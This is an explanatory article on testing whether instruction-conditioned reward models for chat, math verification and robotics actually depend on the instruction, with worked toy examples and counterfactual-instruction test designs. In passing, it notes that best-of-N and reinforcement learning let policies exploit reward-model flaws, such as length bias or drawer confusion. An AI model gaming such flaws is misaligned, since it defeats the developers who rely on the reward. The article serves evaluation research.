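# Testing whether instruction-conditioned reward models actually use the instruction

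## What is an instruction-conditioned reward model, and what counts as using the instruction?

A reward model is a learned model that scores how well an output meets an instruction. Developers use the scores to train language models and robots, to pick the best of several attempts at a task, and to compare systems. All of these uses require the score to depend on what the instruction asked for, but sometimes it hardly does. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm the instruction "open the middle drawer" and scored videos of its attempts with Robometer, a reward model for robots whose scores run from 0 to 1. Attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead averaged 0.59, while attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.34 and other failures averaged 0.01. The first two averages come from only 10 and 13 trials, and in simulation the two kinds of attempt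 scored about the same. Even equal scores are a problem, though, because opening the upper drawer does not meet the instruction.

Robometer's score clearly tracked whether a drawer opened. Whether the word "middle" affected the score is a separate question, and asking whether the model "uses the instruction" is too vague to answer it.

### Four kinds of scorer

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes an instruction x and an output y and returns a number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) adds the condition that, for a fixed x, outputs with higher scores should be preferable to those with lower scores. This condition does not cover comparisons between instructions, so an output that scores 3 for one instruction is not necessarily better than an output that scores 2 for another. "Instruction-conditioned" only means that x is an input, and the network can still compute a score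 that barely depends on x.

Chat reward models learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a language model with a small extra output layer so that the chosen response scores higher. The resulting model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single unbounded number. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers mostly use this score for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy (the model that produces the outputs) so that its outputs score higher. They can also use it to filter candidate responses for training data.

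A verifier takes a question x and a worked solution y and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) writes the ideal version as P(y is correct | x), which makes the question part of the definition. Outcome reward models judge the solution by its final answer, while process reward models score each step given the question and the steps before it. Developers use verifiers to choose among sampled solutions and to train models on reasoning tasks.

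A judge is a general language model that receives its scoring task as a prompt. The prompt contains the original request, one or more outputs and usually a grading criterion, which also counts as part of the instruction. The judge may return a rating, a choice between two outputs or a written critique. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) associates judging most closely with written critiques. Judges are most often used for evaluation. Getting a usable number from a judge can take some work. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a one-digit rating ten times per response in *Poolwise* and averaged the digits.

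Robot reward models take camera images and a command as input. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that scores progress over a whole episode from 1 to 5, then used those scores for reinforcement learning on real robots. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward model, built on a vision-language model with four billion parameters, that estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame. The paper used this model for reinforcement learning, filtering demonstrations and detecting failures.

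### Reward gap, best-of-N and AUROC

Three measures recur in work on all of these models, and a small example with invented numbers illustrates them. Suppose a chat reward model scores four answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, a planned city founded in 1913 | yes | 3.1 |
| Sydney, the harbour city with the famous opera house | no | 2.6 |
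| Canberra | yes | 2.0 |
| Australia is big | no | 0.4 |

The reward gap is the difference between the scores of two outputs under the same instruction. The gap between the longer Canberra answer and the Sydney answer is 0.5. Most chat reward models are trained with the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which converts the gap into the probability that a person prefers the first output, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.62. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 100 to every score in the table would not change the probability.

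Best-of-N means sampling N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Best-of-4 returns the longer Canberra answer, which is correct. If the policy had produced only the Sydney answer and the bare "Canberra", best-of-2 would have returned Sydney. Sampling more outputs doesn't always help, because a fifth answer that praised Sydney at greater length might score 3.3 and win. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a larger N makes it easier to find an output that exploits flaws in the reward model.

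AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. Two correct and two incorrect answers make four pairs. The model orders three of them correctly but scores the bare "Canberra" below Sydney, so its AUROC is 0.75. This is the average of 1.0 against "Australia is big" and 0.5 against Sydney. If the test set had contained ten weak answers for every plausible wrong one, the average would have been close to 1 despite chance performance on the plausible ones. Something similar happened with the simulated drawers, where Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures and 0.539 against attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

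### Three things "using the instruction" can mean

The weakest claim is that the score changes when the instruction changes. Suppose the question in the example becomes "What is the largest city in Australia?" and all four scores rise by one point. The gaps between the scores are unchanged, so the model still ranks Canberra first, although Sydney is now the right answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the general point that adding a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to any reward model's scores changes no comparison between responses to the same prompt and no best-of-N choice. Bradley–Terry training leaves c(x) undetermined for the same reason.

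Because c(x) depends only on the prompt, it contributes nothing to choosing between two answers to the same question, but it can help with data filtering. When developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring 30 percent, c(x) affects which prompts the kept responses come from. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, which they estimated on separately generated responses. The helpfulness of the kept responses then fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

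A stronger claim is that the score changes in the right direction. When the instruction changes, the score of an output that fits the new instruction better should rise relative to the score of one that fits it worse. Testing this requires comparing outputs, since a single output's score can fall just because the model scores everything lower under the new instruction.

Robometer satisfies the weak claim but not this stronger one. Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos from the simulated drawer task, changing only the command. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every kind of attempt, so the command did affect the score. With "open the top drawer", scores should have risen for attempts that had opened the top drawer, but they fell from 0.619 to 0.602, while scores for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.679 to 0.747. The score depended on the kind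 of task the command named but did not correctly reflect which drawer it named.

The remaining claim is that the model needs the instruction to rank outputs well. To test it, one hides the instruction and sees how much worse the ranking becomes. Xu and colleagues did this with a verifier that chose among 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 64.4% without a verifier, 66.5% when the verifier chose with the question in view, and 66.1% when it chose without the question. About four fifths of the gain survived. Yet the same verifier's scores moved a good deal when the experimenters replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. Its scores changed with the instruction, then, and it barely needed the instruction to rank. (Whether they changed in the right direction is harder to say, since the measure was the absolute size of the change.)

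Whether a reward model needs the instruction depends as much on the outputs it scores as on the model. Sixteen attempts at one problem all address that problem, and a worked solution often repeats enough of the question that a mistake is visible without it. A verifier might be able to check a solution against the question but rarely need to when scoring such a pool.

The pool of responses can also be built so that a scorer needs the instruction to rank them correctly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four responses to each task, written in different styles, and four prompts, each of which makes a different response the best one. When the task is to define armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the same response first every time, so its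 accuracy would be 25%. On pairs it would get exactly half right, because whichever response it preferred would be correct under one prompt and wrong under the other. The best of the 24 reward models tested reached 49.27% on the choice among four and 69.97% on pairs. Both figures are well above those baselines, so the prompt does influence the ranking, but the model still picks the wrong response out of four slightly more often than the right one. The prompts differ mainly in the style they call for, so the result may not hold for instructions that differ in a fact or a named object.

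### Judgements that do not need the instruction

A score can respond to the instruction in the right direction and still be wrong. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for describing this. It treats a score as the sum of a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the output, and a prompt-related reward, which depends on both the instruction and the output.

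Suppose that in the Australian example the bare answer "Canberra" gets 0.5 for how it reads and 1.5 for fitting the question, for its total of 2.0. The Sydney answer is fuller and more polished, so it gets 1.9 for how it reads and 0.7 for fit, for its total of 2.6. If the question instead asks for the largest city and the two fit scores swap, "Canberra" drops to 1.2 and Sydney rises to 3.4. Both scores move in the right direction, but Sydney wins under both questions because its prompt-free lead of 1.4 is larger than the 0.8 advantage in fit that either answer can get from the question. A model like this responds correctly to the instruction but gives it too little weight, and a test that only checked the direction of the changes would pass it.

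In real models too, the reward gap between two responses can come largely from prompt-free reward. When Mao and colleagues replaced each prompt given to a strong chat reward model with others from the same dataset, the gaps stayed centred near their original values.

The prompt-free part need not be zero, although Mao and colleagues lean toward the view that it should be when they describe a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice. *RRM* (2024) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) use the word "artifact" for features of a response that affect the score without reflecting what the prompt asked for. The word fits some features, such as length. *RRM* gives the example of a training set in which 80% of the preferred responses are the longer ones, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

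Some outputs, however, are bad under almost any instruction, such as garbled text, a calculation that states 7 × 8 = 54, or a robot arm knocking its target onto the floor. A good reward model should be able to give these low scores without using the instruction. Even in the drawer case, the prompt-free part was somewhat useful, since an arm that opens some drawer has usually done better than one that hovers in front of the cabinet.

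How much a reward model needs to use the instruction depends on which instructions it will receive. A preference for long answers does little harm if every user asks for detailed explanations, but a lot if some ask for one word. If a robot is only ever told to open the middle drawer, its reward model can always favour that drawer without understanding "middle", but it will fail when someone asks for the top one.

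## Why can a model score well in training without reading the instruction?

A reward model can score well without reading the prompt even on chat data, which contains many thousands of different prompts rather than one fixed robot command. This is because each prompt comes with its own responses, and the training loss only compares responses to the same prompt.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

For one training pair, call the response that a person chose y_w and the one they rejected y_l. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to that choice:

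loss = log(1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The loss is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.13 for a gap of 2, and 2.13 for a gap of −2, where the model has the order wrong. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

The formula includes the instruction x but doesn't require r to depend on it. Mao and colleagues point out that the possible responses vastly outnumber the examples in any dataset, so different examples typically contain different responses. The model can therefore widen the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and so lower the loss, even if its scores depend on the responses alone. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, also note that such datasets compare prompt-response pairs with one another only sparsely.

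Suppose no response in the dataset appears under more than one prompt. Then for any reward model r(x, y), we can define a scorer g(y) that returns r(x, y) for the one prompt x that y appears with. This scorer doesn't take the prompt as input, but it produces the same gap as r on every training pair and therefore has the same loss. Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't help, because each new response still appears under only one prompt.

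As defined, g is a lookup table and would be useless on new responses. In practice, though, some simple property of the response could approximate g and also carry over to new responses. Length is the best-known candidate.

### A toy dataset

In the first three of these invented pairs, the longer response wins.

| | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why is the sky blue? | Air scatters blue light more strongly than red | Because of air | +5 |
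| 2 | How do I boil an egg? | Lower it into boiling water and wait eight minutes | Use hot water | +6 |
| 3 | What should I give a gardener? | A pair of good secateurs or some tulip bulbs | Something nice | +7 |
| 4 | What is the capital of Australia? Answer in one word. | Canberra | The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra | −8 |

If the score is half a point per word, the gaps on the first three pairs are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the average loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. At one point per word it is 0.003, so using the prompt could barely reduce it further. The updates also shrink as the gap grows. The strength of the update from a pair is 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 but only 0.05 at a gap of 3. Once length has created a gap of that size, the pair contributes about a tenth as much to learning anything else, such as whether the response answered the question.

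The fourth pair breaks the length rule. At half a point per word, its loss is 4.0, which raises the average loss over all four pairs to 1.04. That is worse than giving every response the same score. The lowest average loss now possible with a pure length rule is about 0.62, at roughly an eighth of a point per word.

That defeats the length rule, but it doesn't force the model to use the prompt. The model can still fit all four labels by giving the lone word "Canberra" a high score and applying the length rule to everything else.

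A fifth pair would rule this out if it had the same two responses as pair 4, the prompt "What is the capital of Australia? Answer in a full sentence", and the opposite label. A scorer that ignores the prompt must give pairs 4 and 5 gaps of equal size and opposite sign, so its total loss on them is lowest when the gap is zero, at 0.69 per pair. If responses almost never recur under a second prompt, ordinary preference data contains hardly any such matched pairs.

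Mao and colleagues deliberately added such pairs by taking examples from an existing preference dataset, swapping the labels, and appending a request for the shortest or longest possible response, whichever fitted the swapped label. A one-billion-parameter model trained on this data in the ordinary way still had gaps that came mostly from prompt-free reward. Its average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original data alone. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the size of the drop should not be given much weight. Still, training on data that penalises ignoring the prompt does not seem to reliably stop a model from doing so.

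### How well do shortcuts fit real preferences?

People tend to favour longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed people's ratings of AI responses, controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, the strongest association of any feature. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the lengths of chosen and rejected responses overlapped too much for length alone to separate them. A model that ignores the prompt can therefore gain some accuracy by favouring longer responses, but it would have to combine length with other cues to score very well.

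Models readily pick up the length cue. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a large dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, after swapping some of the labels at random. With half the labels swapped, there was no preference left to learn, but the models' scores correlated with length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A correlation of 0.39 is far from ranking by length alone, but it suggests that these models fall back on length.

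The toy model's trick of memorising "Canberra" has a real counterpart too. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, arranged so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for the other 5. Comparing the two groups of runs shows which pairs the model gets right only after training on them. On unseen pairs the models favoured the longer, more complex response by default. Where people had preferred the simpler one, the models tended to need that exact pair in training. In one of the two datasets, PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorisation had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. (The study measures associations between features of the pairs and the models' success on them, so it can't say what computation produced the scores.)

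### Robot demonstrations

Robot data often contains no failures, whereas preference data includes a rejected response for every prompt. Lee and colleagues describe the large public robot collections as heavily skewed toward successful demonstrations. One of them, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and each demonstration comes with a command describing the task.

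On data like this, a model that only has to predict whether the robot succeeded can score well by always outputting "yes". On Lee and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale, a constant score of 5 would be correct for every complete demonstration.

A model can predict progress frame by frame without reading the instruction, because progress in a successful video mostly rises with time. The model can estimate it from the frame's position in the video or from visual signs of how far along the episode is. For example, a gripper lowering a cup onto a rack is probably near the end of its episode, and one hovering above an untouched table is probably near the start.

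The scene can also reveal the command. If nearly every video that shows a sponge beside a spill comes with "wipe the table", the words add almost nothing to the image. When each video appears with only one command, a scorer given only the video can match the training loss of any scorer given both. Lee and colleagues break this pattern by also pairing videos with commands they do not fulfil, and by cutting successful videos short.

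The make-up of the data could let a robot reward model score well by using these shortcuts, but that isn't evidence that any particular model uses them.

### Why held-out accuracy can miss the problem

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs they kept out of training. A random split produces test pairs with new prompts and responses but the same structure. If a rule based on response length picks the preferred response in 80% of the training pairs, it will do so in about 80% of the test pairs too.

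Like length, patterns tied to which model wrote a response carry over from the training set to the test set. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that which model wrote a response was the strongest determinant of reward model performance on that dataset. A reward model that relies on these patterns will score better on a test set with responses from the same 21 models. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole response models or whole groups of users instead.

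A separate benchmark can have its own patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the subsets of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, for surface features that predict which response is correct. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words, and length and formatting dominated. In Ties, length had an odds ratio of 2.0. In Precise_IF, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. Ideally, a subset whose labels depend on the instruction would give this result, but the search could have missed patterns that its features cannot express.

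In robotics, Lee and colleagues describe OpenGVL, a leaderboard that scores models by how well their progress estimates follow the order of frames in expert videos. The videos show only successful demonstrations, so a model that could tell from the images how late each frame comes would get a perfect score whatever the instruction was.

Reward models can also have nearly the same held-out accuracy but respond quite differently to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with three objectives and got accuracies of 0.745, 0.748 and 0.753 on held-out pairs. When they rescored the responses under randomly chosen wrong prompts, scores fell by about 2.8 standard deviations for one objective and about 2.0 for the other two.

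### Hiding part of the input

A more direct check is to remove part of the input, train a model on the rest, and measure its accuracy. Researchers on language understanding used such partial-input baselines years before anyone applied them to reward models. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task is meant to require both sentences, but *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) showed that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis was correct in about 67% of cases on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, two standard datasets, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" when asked for a contradiction. *Hypothesis Only Baselines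 in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) found that models without the premise did better than always choosing the most common label on most of the ten datasets tested.

Visual question answering had the same problem. Goyal and colleagues (2017) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. To counter this, they collected pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. The fifth toy pair applies the same idea to prompts.

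The equivalent for preference data would be a reward model trained on responses without their prompts. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this in *Lost in the Context*. They trained a reward model normally on HH-RLHF, then tested it with increasing amounts of the conversation deleted, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted and 61.8% with 97% deleted.

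The 90% figure understates the prompt's importance, because the remaining tenth is the end of the conversation, where the relevant text tends to be. The 97% figure may overstate it, because the model had never trained on conversations cut like this. A model trained from the start on responses alone might well beat 61.8%.

A weaker check trains a classifier only on the style of the responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ran this check on its own data and concluded that the preference signal there is semantic, because no classifier got above 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That seems fair about style, but a model given the full text of the responses and no prompt would be a stricter test.

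### What the loss leaves open

A high partial-input baseline shows that a dataset allows a model to do well without the instruction, but not that a model trained on the full input ignores it. One reason to expect some use of the prompt is that a chat reward model starts out as a language model, which already processes a response in light of the text before it. Mao and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time. Prompt-related reward gaps still grew during ordinary training on it, though more slowly than the prompt-free gaps in favour of length.

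Training didn't force the Bradley–Terry model in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's comparison to use the prompt either, yet its scores fell by about two standard deviations when the prompts were wrong. Randomly swapping prompts doesn't change the average of a score component that depends only on the prompt, so the drop must reflect how prompt and response fit together. But both responses in a typical pair address the prompt's topic. A model could be very good at detecting a response to some other question and still choose between two relevant answers by their length.

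## How do counterfactual-instruction tests work?

A counterfactual-instruction test scores the same output under two instructions and keeps everything else fixed, so any difference between the scores comes from the instruction. To interpret that difference, the experimenter needs to know how a good reward model's score would change, which depends on how the two instructions differ.

### Ways to change the instruction

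Suppose the original instruction is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the output is "Canberra".

| Change | New instruction | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (none) | How much the ranking needs the instruction |
| Generic instruction | Please respond. | The same, but with some text still in the instruction's place |
| Random swap | How do I boil an egg? | Whether an unrelated instruction lowers the score |
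| Related task | What is the climate of Australia like? | Whether the right topic is enough for a high score |
| Near-miss instruction | What is the capital of Austria? | Whether a single decisive detail affects the score |
| Reversed instruction | Name an Australian city that is not the capital. | Whether the preference between two outputs flips |
| Paraphrase | Which city is Australia's capital? | How much the wording alone affects the score |

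Deleting the instruction or replacing it with a generic one removes information without setting a new task. There is no new correct answer, so the experimenter checks how well the scores still match the original labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used an empty prompt and the generic instructions "Please respond." and "Write something."

The random-swap test paired each response with four other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. A second version used only random prompts within 10% of the original prompt's length, in case prompt length affected the scores. Other versions used the prompts closest to the original in wording or meaning.

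Near-miss instructions take more work because they must be close to the original but call for a different output. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) searched existing datasets for pairs of instructions whose embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) had a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The upper limit was meant to exclude pairs that mean the same thing. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 tasks for two-armed robots, instead altered each command's target object, action, placement or constraint.

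Reversing the instruction should reverse the reward model's preference. If the model prefers one of two letters when the criterion is formality, it should prefer the other when the criterion is informality. A model that mostly scores general quality will keep choosing the same letter.

### The two-by-two design

As the first section explained, one output's score is not enough to tell whether a model responds correctly to a new instruction, so the test needs a second output. One of Shen and colleagues' examples has these four parts:

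- x1: What does RAM stand for in computing?
- x2: What does ROM stand for in computing?
- y1: Random access memory
- y2: Read-only memory

The experimenter scores both outputs under both instructions. To see what the four scores reveal, write each one as a sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + g(x, y)

Here a(x) depends only on the instruction (it is the quantity called c(x) in the first section), b(y) is the prompt-free reward, and g(x, y) depends on how the instruction and output go together. The reward gap between y1 and y2 under each instruction is then:

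gap under x1 = b(y1) − b(y2) + g(x1, y1) − g(x1, y2)

gap under x2 = b(y1) − b(y2) + g(x2, y1) − g(x2, y2)

The a terms have cancelled, because both outputs in a gap share an instruction. Subtracting the gap under x2 from the gap under x1 cancels the b terms as well:

difference = g(x1, y1) − g(x1, y2) − g(x2, y1) + g(x2, y2)

Only terms in g remain. A difference of zero means that the instruction has no effect on how far apart the two outputs are. A positive difference means that changing the instruction shifts the comparison toward the output that fits, and a negative one means that it shifts the comparison the wrong way. (The split into a, b and g isn't unique, since one could move part of b into g, but every split gives the same difference.)

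Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | y1 | y2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| x2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Changing the instruction moved every score, but the difference between the gaps is zero because only a(x) changed, rising by one point. The model prefers y1 just as strongly when y1 is the wrong answer.

A second model gives these scores:

| | y1 | y2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
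| x2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The difference is now 2, and both scores moved in the right direction. But y1 still outscores the other answer under x2, where y1 is wrong, just as the polished Sydney answer got the higher score under both questions in the first section.

A stricter pass condition catches this by requiring y1 to score higher than y2 under x1, and y2 to score higher than y1 under x2. The model would have passed if the scores under x2 had been 2 for y1 and 3 for y2. Any model that passes has a positive difference, but a model with a positive difference can still fail, as the second table shows.

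The strict condition is also useful because a model that ignores the instruction can never meet it. Such a model gets half of the individual comparisons right but has a pass rate of 0%, while choosing at random would give 25%. Pass rates can also be compared between models, whereas the difference between the gaps depends on each model's scale. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the difference by ten without changing any preferences.

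### The design applied to real scores

The simulated drawer test by Luo and colleagues, described in the first section, fits this design. Robometer scored the middle-drawer attempts higher by an average of 0.060 under "open the middle drawer" and 0.145 under "open the top drawer", so the first gap minus the second is −0.085.

They also checked whether combining the scores from the two commands would give a better reward. For each attempt, they subtracted the score under the top-drawer command from the score under the middle-drawer command. If the model responded correctly to the drawer's name, the difference would be largest for attempts that opened the middle drawer. But the AUROC was 0.19, far below chance, so subtracting the wrong command's score did not fix the reward.

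In some tests, a positive difference is undesirable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for the prompt with a white person scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the prompt with a black person. Responses written for the prompt with a black person also scored higher under the prompt with a white person, but only by 0.153.

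The white version therefore raised scores in both cases. Unlike that shared rise, the remaining difference of 0.178 can change a ranking, because it favours responses written for the group the prompt names. According to the paper, reinforcement learning on these scores would reward a policy for tailoring its responses to each group.

### Tests with one output

Some tests skip the second output and only check whether an output scores higher under its own instruction than under a wrong one. Shen and colleagues call this instruction consistency. They use response consistency for comparing two outputs under one instruction. Instruction consistency doesn't cancel a(x). In the first table above, y1 fails the check, scoring 4 under its own instruction and 5 under the other, while y2 passes, but neither result is evidence about fit. Bradley–Terry training leaves a(x) undetermined, so a failure is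 hard to interpret for most chat reward models.

One way to measure the problem is to replace the response with a fixed reply that fits no particular prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." With this reply, the original prompt outscored all four random prompts about 20% of the time, which is chance. But when the alternatives were three related tasks that a language model had written, two of the six main reward models scored the original prompt highest 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For those two models, some of the apparent penalty for the wrong task came from the prompts themselves.

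Robot videos offer a neater solution because every video contains an earlier state to compare with. Liu and colleagues measured the gain over an episode. For models that score one state at a time, this is the score near the end minus the score near the start. The opening frames act as y2, and both scores use the same command, so a(x) cancels. A successful video passes if its gain is larger under the true command than under every wrong one.

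This is still weaker than the strict two-by-two condition, because the opening frames are not a correct output for any command. A model whose gain was 0.80 under the true command and 0.79 under a wrong one would pass, even though it would give a robot nearly the full reward for doing a task other than the one commanded.

### How the measures compare

The three sets of scores above show how the choice of measure affects the conclusion. In each set, y1 scores 4 and y2 scores 1 under x1.

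| Scores under x2 | Average absolute change | Preference reversed? | Rank correlation | Difference between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | no | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | yes | −1 | 4 |

**Absolute score change** is the easiest to compute, and Xu and colleagues used it to test mathematical verifiers. It can't distinguish the first two rows because it includes a(x) and discards the direction of the change. A small value is more informative than a large one, because if no score changes much, the instruction can't be having much effect.

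**The rate of reversed preferences** is the share of pairs whose order changes. It should be 100% in a two-by-two test if the model was right under x1, and 0% for paraphrases. A random swap has no correct rate. If the new instruction is about boiling an egg, neither "Canberra" nor "Sydney" is a good answer, so it doesn't matter which scores higher.

Random swaps can still help estimate the prompt-free gap. Mao and colleagues warn that simply averaging an output's scores over other prompts doesn't isolate this gap properly. Instead, they look for a number to subtract from the gap between two responses under each prompt, so that the remaining preference averages 50% across prompts. Prompts that were more likely to produce those two responses get more weight in this average. If two equally weighted prompts give gaps of 3 and 1, the number is 2, because subtracting it leaves +1 and −1.

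**Rank correlation** compares the order of a pool of outputs before and after the change. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. The correlation isn't affected by a(x), but it gives equal weight to the top and bottom of the pool. If the best two of 16 outputs swap places, the correlation is still 0.997, but best-of-16 returns a different output.

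**Best-of-N accuracy** measures whether the selected output is correct, which is often what developers care about. However, it depends heavily on the pool of candidates. If 15 of 16 solutions are correct, even a model that ignores the question will usually pick a correct one.

**A matrix of all videos against all instructions** extends the two-by-two design to many tasks. Liang and colleagues scored successful videos under every task's instruction, so a good model should give high scores only on the diagonal, where video and instruction match. If rows are instructions and columns are videos, high scores across a row indicate an instruction that raises every score, through a(x), while high scores down a column indicate a video that looks successful under any instruction, through b(y). Any two instructions and their matching videos form a two-by-two test, so ten tasks give 45 tests, although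 most will pair tasks that have little in common.

### What can go wrong

**The old output may still satisfy the new instruction.** A video of a robot picking up an apple is also correct for "pick up a fruit". Even when two instructions look different, their outputs can be interchangeable. For example, one of Shen and colleagues' datasets asks for paraphrases of tweets, and it pairs two tweets about the same American footballer being the first quarterback chosen in a draft. The reference answers are "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked" and "EJ Manuel selected as the 1st QB in the 2013 NFL Draft". Either is a fair paraphrase of either tweet, so a model that fails on this pair hasn't made much of a mistake.

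The drawer test has a milder version of this problem. Some attempts that opened the middle drawer also pulled the top drawer further open, so a high score for them under "open the top drawer" may be correct. Training against Robometer raised the share of attempts that did both by 5.1 percentage points. They could account for some of the result, but they don't explain why attempts that opened only the top drawer scored slightly lower when the command named that drawer.

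A chat reward model may never have seen a response without a prompt in training, so an empty prompt could change its scores simply because the input is unfamiliar. The scores could also stay the same even though the model uses the prompt when there is one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that their generic instructions may have the same problem. Formatting can also affect the results. When they removed the end-of-text marker, the penalty for a random wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use the marker. A test that omits the marker could therefore make these models look much less dependent on the prompt than they are in normal use.

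An output may restate its instruction, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Deleting the question then removes almost no information, so even a model that carefully checks answers against questions could appear not to use the question. Replacing it with the question about Austria can make a model look better than it is, because the model can detect the mismatch by comparing the two country names, without knowing anything about capitals. The bare answer "Canberra" is a better test because it doesn't name the country.

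**Commands from other tasks test only the topic.** Liu and colleagues ran their test once with commands from other tasks and once with near-miss commands, which are altered versions of the true command. Robometer passed for 82.0% of successful videos with other tasks' commands, but only 29.3% with near-miss ones. To pass the near-miss test, the true command must beat four altered versions, so random gains would pass 20% of the time. If the benchmark had included only commands from other tasks, Robometer would have looked good at following commands.

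A model can fail either by giving the same gain under both commands or by giving a larger gain under the wrong one, and it helps to separate the two. When Liu and colleagues changed the object named in the command, Robometer never gave equal gains, but it favored the wrong command 46% of the time. The larger preview model of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which also receives a demonstration of the task, gave equal gains 72% of the time and favored the wrong command 19% of the time.

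### Human checks and paraphrase controls

The most direct way to guard against a faulty test is to have people confirm that each output fits its own instruction and not the other one. This is slow, so most benchmarks use language models for part of the work. Lee and colleagues had a model check that each task description referred to the right objects in the video and that the score was correct, and kept only the examples that passed. Zhou and Li had two language models review their responses and prompts and a third settle disagreements, then inspected a random 20% of the items by hand.

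On 100 of Shen and colleagues' items, the majority vote of three human annotators, all co-authors of the paper, was right 82.8% of the time when choosing the response and 81.7% when choosing the instruction. Some of the items they got wrong may be hard and others may be faulty, as with the tweets. A reward model that reached 80% would therefore be close to human performance.

Paraphrases check for a different problem, that a score can change simply because the wording did. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 paraphrased commands. In one case, a model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". If a near-miss instruction had changed this model's score that much, the change could be mistaken for evidence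 that the model had noticed the altered detail.

The paraphrases must preserve the original meaning, so Jeung and colleagues used three language models to check each one and discarded it if any model detected a difference. In a sample of 210, this removed 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had flagged. It also removed 17 that the annotators had accepted, which reduces the amount of data but does not bias the test toward finding false contradictions.

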